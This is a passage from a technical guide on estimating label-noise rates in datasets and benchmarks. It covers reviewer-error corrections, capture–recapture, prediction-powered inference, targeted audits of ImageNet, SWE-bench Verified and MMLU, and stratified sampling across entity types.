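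If the observed rate is lower than 1 − Sp, the formula gives a negative noise rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. In that study, a model classified pairs of points raised by different reviewers of a scientific paper as similar or dissimilar. On a calibration set with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its false-alarm rate (1 − Sp) was about 3.2%. But with only three false alarms in 94 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so an observed rate of 5% might consist entirely of false alarms.

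The correction also fails when reviewers find nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI model that checked the work of automated customer-transaction agents and caught roughly a fifth of the defects. In one batch, the model flagged nothing, though people confirmed 23 defects. With q = 0, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the sensitivity. The paper also warns against mixing units, since its sensitivity was per type of defect and its flags were per conversation turn. Similarly, an auditor can't use a sensitivity measured per sentence to correct a noise rate per mention.

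### An interval for the corrected rate

The denominator Se + Sp − 1 is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who rejects correct labels as often as wrong ones, and whose verdicts therefore carry no information. When the denominator is close to 0, dividing by it magnifies any inaccuracy in the numerator, which is why *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of unstable corrections and very wide intervals.

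Guo had this problem with ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that an image classifier had misclassified. Two AI models reviewed the labels, and a label counted as wrong if both rejected it. This rule caught only one of the 14 labels that a human annotator had found to be wrong, which made the denominator about 0.06. The correction raised the observed error rate from 4% to 43%, with an interval from 16% to 70%, whereas the annotator had found 10% of the labels to be wrong.

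Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of control items, so their uncertainty has to enter the interval. When the audit and the controls are separate samples, the approximate variance is

variance of π = [variance of q + π² × variance of Se + (1 − π)² × variance of Sp] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes an interval that accounts for all three sources. For the audit with 14 rejections in 200, bell-curve intervals look like this:

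| What the auditor knows | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers assumed perfect | 7.0% | 3.5% to 10.5% |
| Se = 0.8 and Sp = 0.98, known exactly | 6.4% | 1.9% to 10.9% |
| Se from 50 wrong controls, Sp from 100 correct ones | 6.4% | 0.7% to 12.1% |

The correction barely changes the estimate but widens the interval by more than half. Almost all of the extra width in the last row comes from uncertainty about specificity. The specificity term is 13 times as large as the sensitivity term, even though specificity is estimated from twice as many controls. This is because the variance of specificity is multiplied by (1 − π)² and that of sensitivity by the much smaller π². At this noise rate, the best mix of controls is about five correct ones for each wrong one.

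When there are few controls, simulating the interval is safer than relying on the bell curve. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* redraws its 82 scientific papers 10,000 times. Each time, it also draws new values for sensitivity and specificity and applies the correction. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Redrawing whole papers preserves clustering, as redrawing whole abstracts did in the sarcoma audit.

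### Planted errors

An auditor can measure sensitivity by taking annotations known to be correct, giving some of them wrong labels, and mixing the whole set into the reviewers' work without telling them. In the sentence about Anna Reed, William Hill's label would change from "organisation" to "person". The share of planted errors that reviewers reject estimates Se, and the share of untouched controls that they accept estimates Sp. The controls don't count towards the dataset's noise rate.

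It is hard to make planted errors realistic. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers, drawn from a list of 62 kinds of error. The first set was useless because AI models found the errors too easily. Deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure, produced better errors. The equivalent for annotations is to remove a label and see whether the reviewer notices.

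That test contained no clean copies, so it could not measure false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) covers both detection and false alarms. For each of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, AI reviewers received one clean copy and three copies with planted errors, ranging from subtle to blatant. The errors were spread over three copies because a paper full of mistakes would not resemble a real one. An auditor who plants too many wrong labels faces a similar problem, because re-checkers who notice that a third of the labels are wrong will start to expect errors.

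The paper notes that its planted errors may be distributed differently from natural ones. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) suggests that this matters. It tested several automatic methods for finding wrong or missing boxes around objects in images, and all of them performed poorly on real errors, in contrast to earlier tests, which mostly used artificial ones. People probably also find real errors harder to catch than planted ones, because real errors have usually gotten past at least one annotator and perhaps a reviewer, so the obvious ones are already gone. Sensitivity measured on planted errors is therefore best treated as an upper limit, and the noise rate corrected with it is probably still too low.

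Control items with real labels avoid artificial errors but have a similar weakness. For ImageNet-Hard, another benchmark of images that a model had failed on, Guo's correction for misses raised one estimate from 41% to 57%. The correction used control images on which both relabelings of ImageNet agreed. These are probably clearer than average, which would make the annotator look more sensitive than they were.

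### A more careful third review

The alternative to planting errors is to have better-qualified or less hurried experts judge part of the same sample again. They need to see labels that the first reviewers approved as well as labels those reviewers rejected, because checking only the rejections reveals false alarms but no missed errors.

Suppose the first reviewers check 1,000 labels, reject 70 and approve 930. The third review covers all 70 rejections and confirms 50 of them. It also covers a random fifth of the approved labels (186) and finds 3 errors, which scales up to 15 errors among all 930. The corrected noise rate is then (50 + 15) ÷ 1,000, or 6.5%. The first reviewers' sensitivity is 50 ÷ 65, or 77%, and their specificity is 915 ÷ 935, or 98%.

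Three errors are too few for a precise estimate, however. The exact interval for 3 in 186 allows for about 3 to 43 missed errors among the approved labels, so sensitivity could lie between 54% and 94%. Because missed errors are rare among approved labels, most of the third review's effort has to go into checking those labels.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) reports such a check on a cybersecurity benchmark. AI models had reviewed the tasks for inconsistencies in two rounds, which agreed on 1,400 tasks. Human reviewers then judged 90 of these without seeing the models' verdicts, in a sample that included extra tasks from the groups the models had found faulty. They overturned two verdicts, both false alarms, among the 25 tasks they checked from a group of 149. Weighting by group size gives 149 × 2 ÷ 25, or about 12 wrong verdicts among the 1,400 (0.85%). The reviewers found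 no mistakes in the other 65 tasks, but by the rule of three, even a simple random sample of that size with no mistakes would be compatible with an error rate of over 4%, so the check is better evidence about false alarms than about missed errors.

Comparing two independent reviews can show that sensitivity is low. In BIRD, a benchmark where AI systems turn questions into database queries, each reference label is a query meant to be correct. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 200 of BIRD's 1,534 development tasks. Two doctoral students judged each task separately, and two professors settled the disagreements. Together they found 68 wrong annotations, or 34%.

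BIRD's maintainers had meanwhile run their own review, with five doctoral students and engineers from industry, and published a corrected version in November 2025. It changed only 21 of the 68. Judged against the later check, the maintainers' review had a sensitivity of 31%, and counting only the annotations it changed would have put the noise rate at 10.5% instead of 34%. Some of the difference may come from what each team counted as an error. The maintainers also worked partly from users' reports, so they may not have studied every task equally closely. The professors' verdicts could also be wrong, since the two students had agreed on only 86% of a slightly larger set of tasks.

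### Two reviewers and the errors neither found

If two reviewers check the same labels separately, the overlap between their finds shows how much they miss. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12, which suggests a sensitivity of one half. If the second reviewer's 10 finds are half of all errors, there must be 20:

total errors = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

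Together, the two found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so 4 remain unseen. If the sample had 200 labels, the noise rate would be 10% instead of 8%.

Biologists call this method capture–recapture. According to Webster and Kemp's *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), the Danish biologist Petersen devised it in 1896 to count fish, by marking some and counting the marked ones in a later catch. Software engineers have long used it to estimate how many defects two inspectors have missed in a program. The method requires a record of who found which error, but many audits publish only the final verdicts. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops less precise estimates for cases without that record.

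With such small numbers the result is rough. A common variant by Chapman adds one to each count:

total errors = 13 × 11 ÷ 7 − 1 = 19.4

The standard error is about 3, so the true total could plausibly be anything from the 16 errors already found to about 25. Webster and Kemp calculate the exact distribution and conclude that the usual formulas often give estimates that are too small.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes the reviewers miss errors independently. Some errors are obvious and others subtle, so the reviewers tend to find the same ones. Suppose a sample contains 10 obvious errors and 30 subtle ones, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each obvious error and a 10% chance of finding each subtle one. On average, each reviewer finds 11 errors, 6.7 of which the other also finds. The formula then gives 11 × 11 ÷ 6.7, or about 18 errors, although there are 40.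 These counts are almost the same as those in the first example, so the auditor could not detect the problem from them.

Shared training, a shared misreading of the guidelines, or a shared list of suspected faults (like the one available to the SWE-Bench Pro engineers) has the same effect. The calculation leaves out any error that no reviewer can recognise, so the estimate of label noise is usually a minimum.

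Two other problems push the estimate upwards. Reviewers may tend to find different errors, and they may raise false alarms. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) discusses an earlier attempt to count links between mathematical statements by searching for citations by label and by name. Authors normally use only one of the two, so the searches rarely found the same link, and the estimated total was too high. The paper also describes how ecologists who identify animals by their genes sometimes misread a sample and create a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again. A reviewer's false alarm likewise adds to that reviewer's count but rarely to the overlap. If 2 of the first reviewer's 12 finds were false alarms, the estimate should be 10 × 10 ÷ 6, or about 17 instead of 20.

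The two relabelings of ImageNet show how badly this estimate can go wrong. By Guo's counts, Volkov's team rejected 5,410 labels and Beyer's 7,456, with 3,008 in common. If we count every rejection as a real error, the formula gives 5,410 × 7,456 ÷ 3,008, or about 13,400 wrong labels. That is 27% of the 48,912 images compared, far above either team's own figure. But the teams worked to different standards, so many of the labels that only one team rejected are probably not errors that the other missed. Someone has to settle those disagreements before the formula can give a meaningful estimate.

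### Model verdicts on everything, expert verdicts on some

AI models can now judge every annotation in a dataset at low cost, but their verdicts are biased. Prediction-powered inference uses expert verdicts on a random subset to measure that bias and remove it:

noise rate = model's rate on all items + (experts' rate on the subset − model's rate on the subset)

The model's rate comes from so many items that chance hardly affects it. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) explains that model labels give a precise but biased estimate, and that the hand audit measures the bias. The idea builds on a survey method from the 1930s.

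Zhou and colleagues, for example, check BIRD with a system in which four AI models each write their own query for every task. The system combines the results with other clues to predict whether the reference query is wrong. On the 200 tasks that the researchers had checked, it flagged 77, of which 62 were real errors, and missed 6 other errors. It therefore flagged 38.5% of the tasks, 4.5 percentage points more than the 34% that the researchers had found to be wrong. If the system flagged 42% of the entire development set, subtracting those 4.5 points would give a corrected estimate of 37.5%. Zhou and colleagues instead calibrate with the system's measured precision and recall and get about 37%.

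The estimate is more precise because chance now affects only the differences between the system's verdicts and the experts'. The two disagreed on just 21 of the 200 tasks. The experts' verdicts alone give a margin of error of about ±6.6 percentage points. Adding the system's verdicts on the whole set reduces it to about ±4.4, which would otherwise take about 440 expert checks.

The same system would do harm on a cleaner dataset. It flagged 15 of the 132 correct tasks, or 11%. If only 6% of labels were wrong, these false alarms would outnumber the real errors, and the estimate would have a variance 80% higher than if the auditor had ignored the system. A refinement called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* sets out, avoids this by giving the model's contribution a weight λ:

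noise rate = experts' rate on the subset + λ × (model's rate on all items − model's rate on the subset)

Setting λ = 0 removes the model's influence, and setting λ = 1 gives the original formula. In this example the best weight is about one third, which cuts the variance by about a quarter. With the best weight, predictions from a poor model do very little harm to the auditor's estimate.

The Rogan–Gladen formula could also correct a model's verdicts. An auditor can in principle reuse sensitivity and specificity measured on another dataset, but Guo's results show that this can make the estimate badly wrong. On a set of ImageNet-Hard images with a known noise rate of 32.4%, the two AI reviewers rejected 17% of labels. Correcting this figure with their error rates on random ImageNet images gave exactly 32.4%, but using their error rates on two sets of difficult images gave 5.8% and 14.1%. The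 published precision and recall imply that the models falsely rejected about 14% of correct labels on the first difficult set, compared with under 3% on random images. Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem because experts re-check a sample of the same dataset.

Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, apply a related correction to 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. Companies pay landowners for improvements in biodiversity, so a wrongly labelled species can change the payment. Their method, ATLAS, groups records by species label and camera station and predicts each group's error rate from the checks made so far. It then picks a group, favouring large ones with uncertain labels, and an expert checks a random record in it. Each check yields a new estimate:

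new estimate = predicted rate for the dataset + weight × (expert's verdict − predicted rate for the group)

The verdict is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. The weight is the group's share of all the records divided by its chance of selection. Suppose a group contains 20% of the records, has a 40% chance of selection and has a predicted error rate of 10%. The weight is 0.5, so a wrong label raises the estimate by 45 percentage points and a correct one lowers it by 5. If the prediction is right, these changes average out to zero. If it is wrong, they correct for the error on average, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the predictions are.

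In 100 simulated audits, ATLAS needed a median of 603 expert checks to reach a margin of two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method. Both methods produce intervals that stay valid whenever the auditor stops, unlike the Wald intervals, which ended audits too early. The way ATLAS chooses records accounts for only a small part of the reduction, since it needed 814 checks when it chose them entirely at random. On the corrected CoNLL-2003 data, choosing records this way only reduced the number of checks from 293 to 281.

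Lin and colleagues treat the experts' verdicts as correct, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Prediction-powered estimates have the same limitation, because they estimate what the experts would have found if they had checked the whole dataset. If the experts miss one error in five and never flag a correct label, a dataset with 20% noise will appear to have 16%. A margin of error of two percentage points would then give an interval of 14% to 18%, which excludes the true rate.

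## Audits that search for likely errors

An expert who re-checks 500 random labels in a dataset with 2% noise will find about ten errors. That is enough for a rough estimate of the noise rate, but random checking is a slow way to repair a dataset. A team that wants to fix errors will usually prefer a targeted audit, which covers only suspicious labels. Often more than half of these labels turn out to be wrong. The noise rate of the whole dataset may be many times lower than that share, and the two are easy to confuse.

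### How models pick suspects

The simplest sign of a likely error is that a classifier gives the reference label a very low probability and another label a high one. For William Hill in the sentence about Anna Reed, a model might give "organisation" 95% and "person" 3%. If the reference label is "person", the audit flags the mention. Models usually predict some classes with higher probability than others, so a single cut-off would mostly flag items from the harder classes. Confident learning, a widely used method from 2021, therefore sets a separate threshold for each class, equal to the model's average probability for that class on items with that label. It flags an item when the probability of a class other than its reference label reaches that class's threshold.

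This works only if the model hasn't already learned the label it is checking, because a model can memorise a wrong label and then predict it. Cross-validation prevents this. The auditor splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains a model on nine, uses it to predict the labels of the tenth, and repeats this for each part. With several kinds of model or several random splits, the auditor can also count how many models' predictions differ from each label. A targeted audit of TACRED likewise selected examples to re-check by how many models got them wrong.

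An auditor checking a benchmark may already have answers from dozens of models and can look for unusual patterns in them. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) borrow from educational testing the idea that strong students should do better than weak ones on every question. Suppose five models score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a benchmark, and only the two weakest get a certain question right. The correlation between success on that question and the overall score is −0.87, when it should be positive. The answer key may be wrong, so that the strong models lost the point for a right answer, or the question may require a different skill from the rest. Truong and colleagues derive the positive correlation from the assumption that a single ability explains all the scores, which they acknowledge is only approximately true of real benchmarks.

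Truong and colleagues used a measure that compares each question with all the others to pick the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, then had experts check them. In the best case, 84% of the 50 had a flaw. But a short list can miss many of the errors in a large benchmark. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, an earlier revision had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, so even a perfect list of 50 would cover only 57% of them. Truong and colleagues also count faults in the grading program as flaws, such as accepting "$7" but rejecting "$7.00", which lower a model's score even though the reference label is correct.

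A correlation can't be calculated for a question that every model gets wrong, because the scores don't vary. For these questions, it helps to know whether the models all gave the same answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all missed 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. The answer key was right for most of them. But on seven of the questions, at least 36 models chose the same option, and six of those seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option.

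Agreement among models is weaker evidence of a labeling error when there are few models and they tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) covers MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 of them (8.9%), every usable answer from three models was the same option, and it differed from the answer key. But when two of the models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% if their errors had been unrelated. The paper therefore treats the 134 questions only as candidates for checking.

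### The error rate among suspects

Guo gives a formula that connects the error rate on a list of suspects with the noise rate of the dataset:

θ = πc ÷ f

Here θ is the share of suspects with a wrong label, π is the noise rate of the whole dataset, c is the share of all wrong labels that are on the list, and f is the share of the dataset that is on the list. In a dataset of N labels, πN are wrong, and πcN of those are on the list. The list has fN labels, so θ is πcN divided by fN, which simplifies to πc/f.

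ImageNet's validation images allow a direct test, because Volkov's team has relabelled all of them. Guo took images that classifiers got wrong and counted how many had a wrong label. The last column of the table follows from the formula:

| Images on the list | Share of all images (f) | Wrong labels on the list (θ) | Share of all wrong labels found (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 100% | 11.1% | 100% |
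| Missed by one common classifier | about 25% | 28% | about 63% |
| Missed by four models | 10.8% | 41.4% | 40% |
| Missed by all 66 classifiers | 3.8% | 61% | 21% |

The strictest list has the highest error rate, but it omits about four fifths of the wrong labels. At least one classifier predicted each of these wrong labels, perhaps because it had learned the same mistake from ImageNet's training data. Guo found that each halving of the list multiplies its error rate by about 1.4, which means that about 30% of the errors still on the list are lost each time.

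The result depends somewhat on whose relabelling counts as the truth. With the labels from Beyer's team, 69% of the images that all 66 classifiers missed have a wrong label, instead of 61%. The method of picking suspects makes little difference. Guo also selected an equal number of images to which the classifiers gave the lowest average probability for the original label. Of these, 58% had a wrong label, and 77% were also in the first set.

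A dataset with far fewer errors can produce a list with almost as high an error rate. In the test portion of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, only 0.8% of labels disagree with the most common human answer. Yet about half of the images on Guo's strictest lists for it are mislabelled, for example 7 out of 13. ImageNet's noise rate is about 14 times as high, but the error rate on its strictest list is only 61%. The classifiers rarely misclassify a correctly labelled CIFAR-10 image, so few correct labels end up on the lists. The share of errors on a list therefore depends on how hard the correct labels are for the models to predict as well as on how many labels are wrong.

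Turning the formula around shows what a targeted audit leaves out:

π = fθ ÷ c

Checking the suspected errors gives f and θ. Their product, fθ, is the share of the dataset that experts have confirmed as wrong, which is the lowest the noise rate can be. To calculate the noise rate, the auditor also needs c, and finding c requires checking labels that are not on the list.

### Benchmarks built from images that models fail

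Guo's results suggest that many of the images models get wrong are hard only because the label is wrong. Of the images that all 66 classifiers missed, 61% had a wrong label, 26% were correctly labelled but showed several labelled objects, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. Some benchmark builders deliberately keep the images that models get wrong, assuming these are the hard ones, but they would want only the last group.

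ImageNet-Hard consists of images that the model CLIP misclassified in all 324 crops, which varied in position and zoom. When Guo applied the same rule to ImageNet's validation images, 3.3% met it, and 53.6% of those had a wrong label. The released benchmark has a lower error rate because its makers removed 2,280 images with debatable labels. They estimated from a manual inspection, which they don't describe, that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong.

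About half of ImageNet-Hard's 10,980 images come from ImageNet, so the existing relabelling covers them. For 32% of these, every answer the benchmark accepts is wrong. In the other half, which includes sketches and photographs of objects from odd angles, Guo's single annotator found 41% of labels wrong. Weighting the sources by size gives a noise rate of 36% for the whole benchmark, or 44% with the correction for missed errors. The corrected figure is much less certain, with an interval from 36% to 59%, because the correction is based on only 14 control images with wrong labels.

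ImageNet-A also began with images that a classifier had misclassified, but the same annotator found only 10% of its labels wrong (interval 5% to 16%), compared with 11.1% for ImageNet itself. The 10% excludes 60 of the 200 images, which the annotator could not decide on. Counting all of those labels as correct would lower the rate to 7%, and counting them all as wrong would raise it to 37%. So there is no sign that choosing misclassified images raised the share of wrong labels, though the sample can't rule that out.

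One probable reason is that people went through the misclassified images and kept clear pictures of single objects. The other is that ImageNet-A uses only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Guo applied ImageNet-A's selection rule to ImageNet's images of those 200 classes. With all 1,000 classes as possible answers, 6.9% of the images met the rule, and 28% of those had a wrong label. With only the 200 classes, 2.3% met it and 24.1% of those had a wrong label, although the curve that fitted the other lists predicted 60.4% for a list that short. A mislabelled picture may well show something from one of the 800 excluded classes. If the classifier can't choose that class, it may predict the original label, which would keep the image off the list.

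### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks. Software engineers selected them in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three engineers had independently reviewed each candidate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of the tasks that looked most suspicious, which were the 138 that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs of the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team re-verified every issue that any of them raised.

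They found that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) were flawed. In 49 of them, the tests required particular details of the code and so rejected solutions that worked. One task's tests, for example, import a function named "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentions. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description left out. One description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The other seven had various faults.

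The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. Dividing the 82 flawed tasks by all 500 gives 16.4%, which is the minimum for the whole benchmark because OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks. If only half of the flawed tasks were among the 138 it reviewed, the true rate would be 33%. If all 362 unreviewed tasks were flawed, it would be 89%.

The true figure is probably much closer to the lower end. A test that rejects correct solutions makes models fail, so o3 should rarely have passed one consistently unless it had memorized the official solution from its training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a parameter memorized from the software's release notes. If o3 had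 also memorized some solutions, it could have passed unfair tests consistently, and those tasks would not have looked suspicious.

As in SWE-Bench Pro, tests that check too little are even harder to find this way. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified (26 tasks) have insufficient tests. If none of these were among the 82 tasks OpenAI found flawed, the combined share of tasks found flawed would be 21.6%.

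Wang and colleagues had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, without selecting tasks by whether models failed them. The agent reported major issues in 25.7% of the tasks. These are still only suspected issues, and human reviewers checked only issues that the agent had reported. They fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major issues from 12 benchmarks, and 92% of 25 from SWE-bench Verified. These percentages measure how often the agent's reports are right, but not how many flaws it missed.

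To estimate how many faults the agent misses, Wang and colleagues compared its reports on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had fixed independently. The agent had found 14 of them. False reports make the 25.7% figure too high and missed faults make it too low, but it is unclear which effect is larger because the two checks cover different benchmarks and the second includes only 21 faults.

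### Two audits of MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from virology to law. Two audits of its answer keys have produced figures that seem to conflict, 6.49% and 91%.

The lower figure comes from a random audit. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) drew 100 questions at random from every subject, 5,700 in all, and had 14 experts re-annotate them to create MMLU-Redux. More than 9% of these questions had an error. Weighting the subjects by size lowers the estimate for all of MMLU to 6.49%, because the smaller subjects tend to have higher error rates.

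Virology was by far the worst subject, with errors in 57 of the 100 sampled questions. In one question, about the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks, the answer marked correct is to send in army teams from the EU and the US. Based on the sample of 100, virology's true error rate is estimated to be between 47% and 66%. There is some further doubt because the reviewers did not always agree on which virology questions were faulty. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.67, compared with 0.95 for college chemistry.

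Gema and colleagues also define error broadly, including unclear questions, options that the original makers copied badly, and questions with no correct option or more than one. Of the 57 faulty virology questions, 33 had the wrong option marked as correct.

The higher figure comes from a targeted audit by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder, published as a preprint on December 1, 2026, and summarised in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Yue and Vance gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved.

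One disputed question was about how US net exports and GDP change when someone in the US buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 resolved cases. In one of the remaining two, no option was fully correct, and in the other, the experts chose an option that matched neither the key nor the models' answer.

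| | MMLU-Redux | Yue and Vance |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 100 random questions per subject | Questions on which twelve models unanimously oppose the key |
| Questions with a verdict | 5,700 | 63 of 69 |
| What counts as an error | Wrong keys, unclear questions or options, no correct option or several | Wrong keys |
| Main result | 6.49% of MMLU | 91% of the disputed questions |

The 63 wrong keys amount to 1.2% of the 5,406 questions, and that is the minimum. Here there is some evidence about the errors that the models missed, because the 5,406 questions included 85 whose keys the MMLU-Redux experts had already corrected. All twelve models opposed the key on only 34 of them. With c at 34 ÷ 85, or 40%, the formula gives

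π = 1.2% ÷ 0.4 = 2.9%

This is another form of the capture–recapture estimate from the previous chapter, with the experts as one reviewer and the twelve models as the other. The result is again probably too low, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors. Allowing only for chance, c could be between 30% and 51%, which would put the noise rate between 2.3% and 3.9%. The 2.9% estimate covers only wrong keys, so it is compatible with 6.49% for errors of every kind.

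Unanimity misses many errors even when each model is usually right. If each model had a 93% chance of choosing the right answer over a wrong key, independently of the others, all twelve would do so for only 42% of wrong keys. Memorisation can also hide errors, because a single model that has memorised the wrong key breaks the unanimity. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, models matched the key on faulty questions about as often as on sound ones, or more often. They suggest that the models may have seen these questions with their wrong answers during training.

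EconoTimes reports that MMLU-Redux had not covered 29 of the 63 wrong keys. This could mean that its experts never sampled these questions, or that they checked them and found nothing wrong. If they missed the errors, the 6.49% estimate would be too low.

### Sampling suspects and non-suspects

An auditor can search for errors and estimate the noise rate in the same audit by also checking some labels that nobody suspects. The auditor has to draw both groups at random and record the chance that each label had of being drawn. Every wrong label then counts in inverse proportion to that chance:

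noise rate = (sum of 1 ÷ chance of selection, over the wrong labels found) ÷ number of labels in the dataset

Suppose a model flags 500 of 10,000 labels. Experts check 250 of the suspects and 250 of the other 9,500 labels:

| | Labels | Checked | Chance of selection | Wrong | Each counts as | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects | 500 | 250 | 1 in 2 | 150 | 2 | 300 |
| Others | 9,500 | 250 | 1 in 38 | 5 | 38 | 190 |

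The estimate is 490 errors in 10,000 labels, or 4.9%. The error rate among the suspect labels is 60%. Counting only the errors among the suspect labels would give an overall rate of 3%, which is too low because almost 40% of the errors are among the other labels.

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the five errors among the other labels. One more or one fewer would change the estimate by 0.38 percentage points, while one more error among the suspect labels would change it by only 0.02. An audit meant to estimate the noise rate should therefore check mostly the other labels. Checking 250 labels in each group gives a margin of error of about 1.7 points, only slightly better than the 1.9 points from checking 500 labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. Checking 80 suspect labels and 420 others lowers it to 1.4 points, which would take about 940 random checks to match. However, experts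 would then find only about 56 errors instead of 155, so a team that mainly wants to repair the dataset may prefer the even split.

The auditor can also give each label its own chance of selection, such as a higher chance the more strongly a model disagrees with the label. But no label's chance should be very small. If a label with a 1 in 1,000 chance is selected and turns out to be wrong, it counts as 1,000 errors and raises the estimated error rate for this dataset by ten percentage points.

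Every item must also have some chance of being selected for the audit. The audit in *From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of twelve language models on medical questions, is careful in most ways but breaks this rule. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys of 612 questions: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models missed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve solved. The questions were shuffled, and Claude could not see which group a question came from or how any other model had answered it. It chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, then checked the 136 keys that Claude had flagged and upheld 125 of the flags.

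Of these 125 questions, 60 were among the 445 and at least 59 were among the 107. That leaves at most six among the 60 questions that every model had solved, a rate of 0% to 10%. Checking those 60 showed that keys are much more reliable where all the models agree with them. But questions outside the three groups, such as those that the four leading models solved and a weaker one missed, had no chance of selection, so the audit can't give a noise rate for the full set of questions. The overall share of 20% (125 of 612) applies only to the mix of questions that was checked.

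The same repair would have taken little extra work for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reviewed all 138 suspects, so each of the 82 flawed tasks it found counts once. If its engineers had also reviewed 60 random tasks from the other 362 and found three flawed, each of those three would count as 362 ÷ 60, or about six. That would add 18 tasks, for an estimate of 100 out of 500, or 20%. The exact interval for three flaws in 60 would put the rate for the whole benchmark between 17% and 26%. Without the random sample, the rate could be anywhere between 16% and 89%.

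## How errors are spread across entity types

Suppose a dataset has a common entity type, with 90% of the mentions and 3% wrong labels, and a rare type, with 10% of the mentions and 30% wrong labels. The noise rate for the whole dataset is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 30%, or 5.7%, while the plain average of the two types' rates is 16.5%. The 5.7% figure doesn't show how noisy the rare type's labels are, just as MMLU's overall error rate of 6.49% doesn't show that 57% of its sampled virology questions have faults.

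Which of the two figures matters depends on how a benchmark averages its scores. Entity benchmarks usually score models by F1, which combines precision (here the share of the model's labels that match the reference) with recall (the share of reference labels that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A micro-averaged score pools the mentions of all types before the calculation, so the common type dominates. A macro-averaged score is the plain average of the separate results for each type. If the metric were simple accuracy instead of F1, a model that labelled every mention correctly would score 94.3% under micro-averaging and 83.5% under macro-averaging. The 5.7% noise rate is therefore the one to compare with micro-averaged scores, and the 16.5% rate is the one to compare with macro-averaged scores.

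### Checking enough of each type

A simple random sample of 250 mentions from this dataset contains only about 25 of the rare type. If reviewers find no errors in those 25, the exact 95% interval for the type's error rate still reaches almost 14%. If they find 8, the Wilson interval runs from 17% to 52%. In either case, the error rate is too uncertain to tell whether the type is usable.

The remedy is to treat the types as strata and draw more of the rare one. The table compares three ways to divide 500 checks, with margins of error in percentage points:

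| Common and rare mentions checked | Common type | Rare type | Whole dataset | Plain average of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 and 50, in proportion to size | ±1.6 | ±12.7 | ±1.9 | ±6.4 |
| 385 and 115 | ±1.7 | ±8.4 | ±1.7 | ±4.3 |
| 250 and 250 | ±2.1 | ±5.7 | ±2.0 | ±3.0 |

The middle row gives the most precise rate for the whole dataset. It follows Neyman allocation, in which each type's share of the checks is proportional to

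share of the dataset × √[p(1 − p)]

where p is the type's noise rate. The auditor has to guess p or estimate it as the checks come in. The equal split is better for the rare type and costs the overall estimate very little, as long as the auditor weights the results by the types' shares of the dataset.

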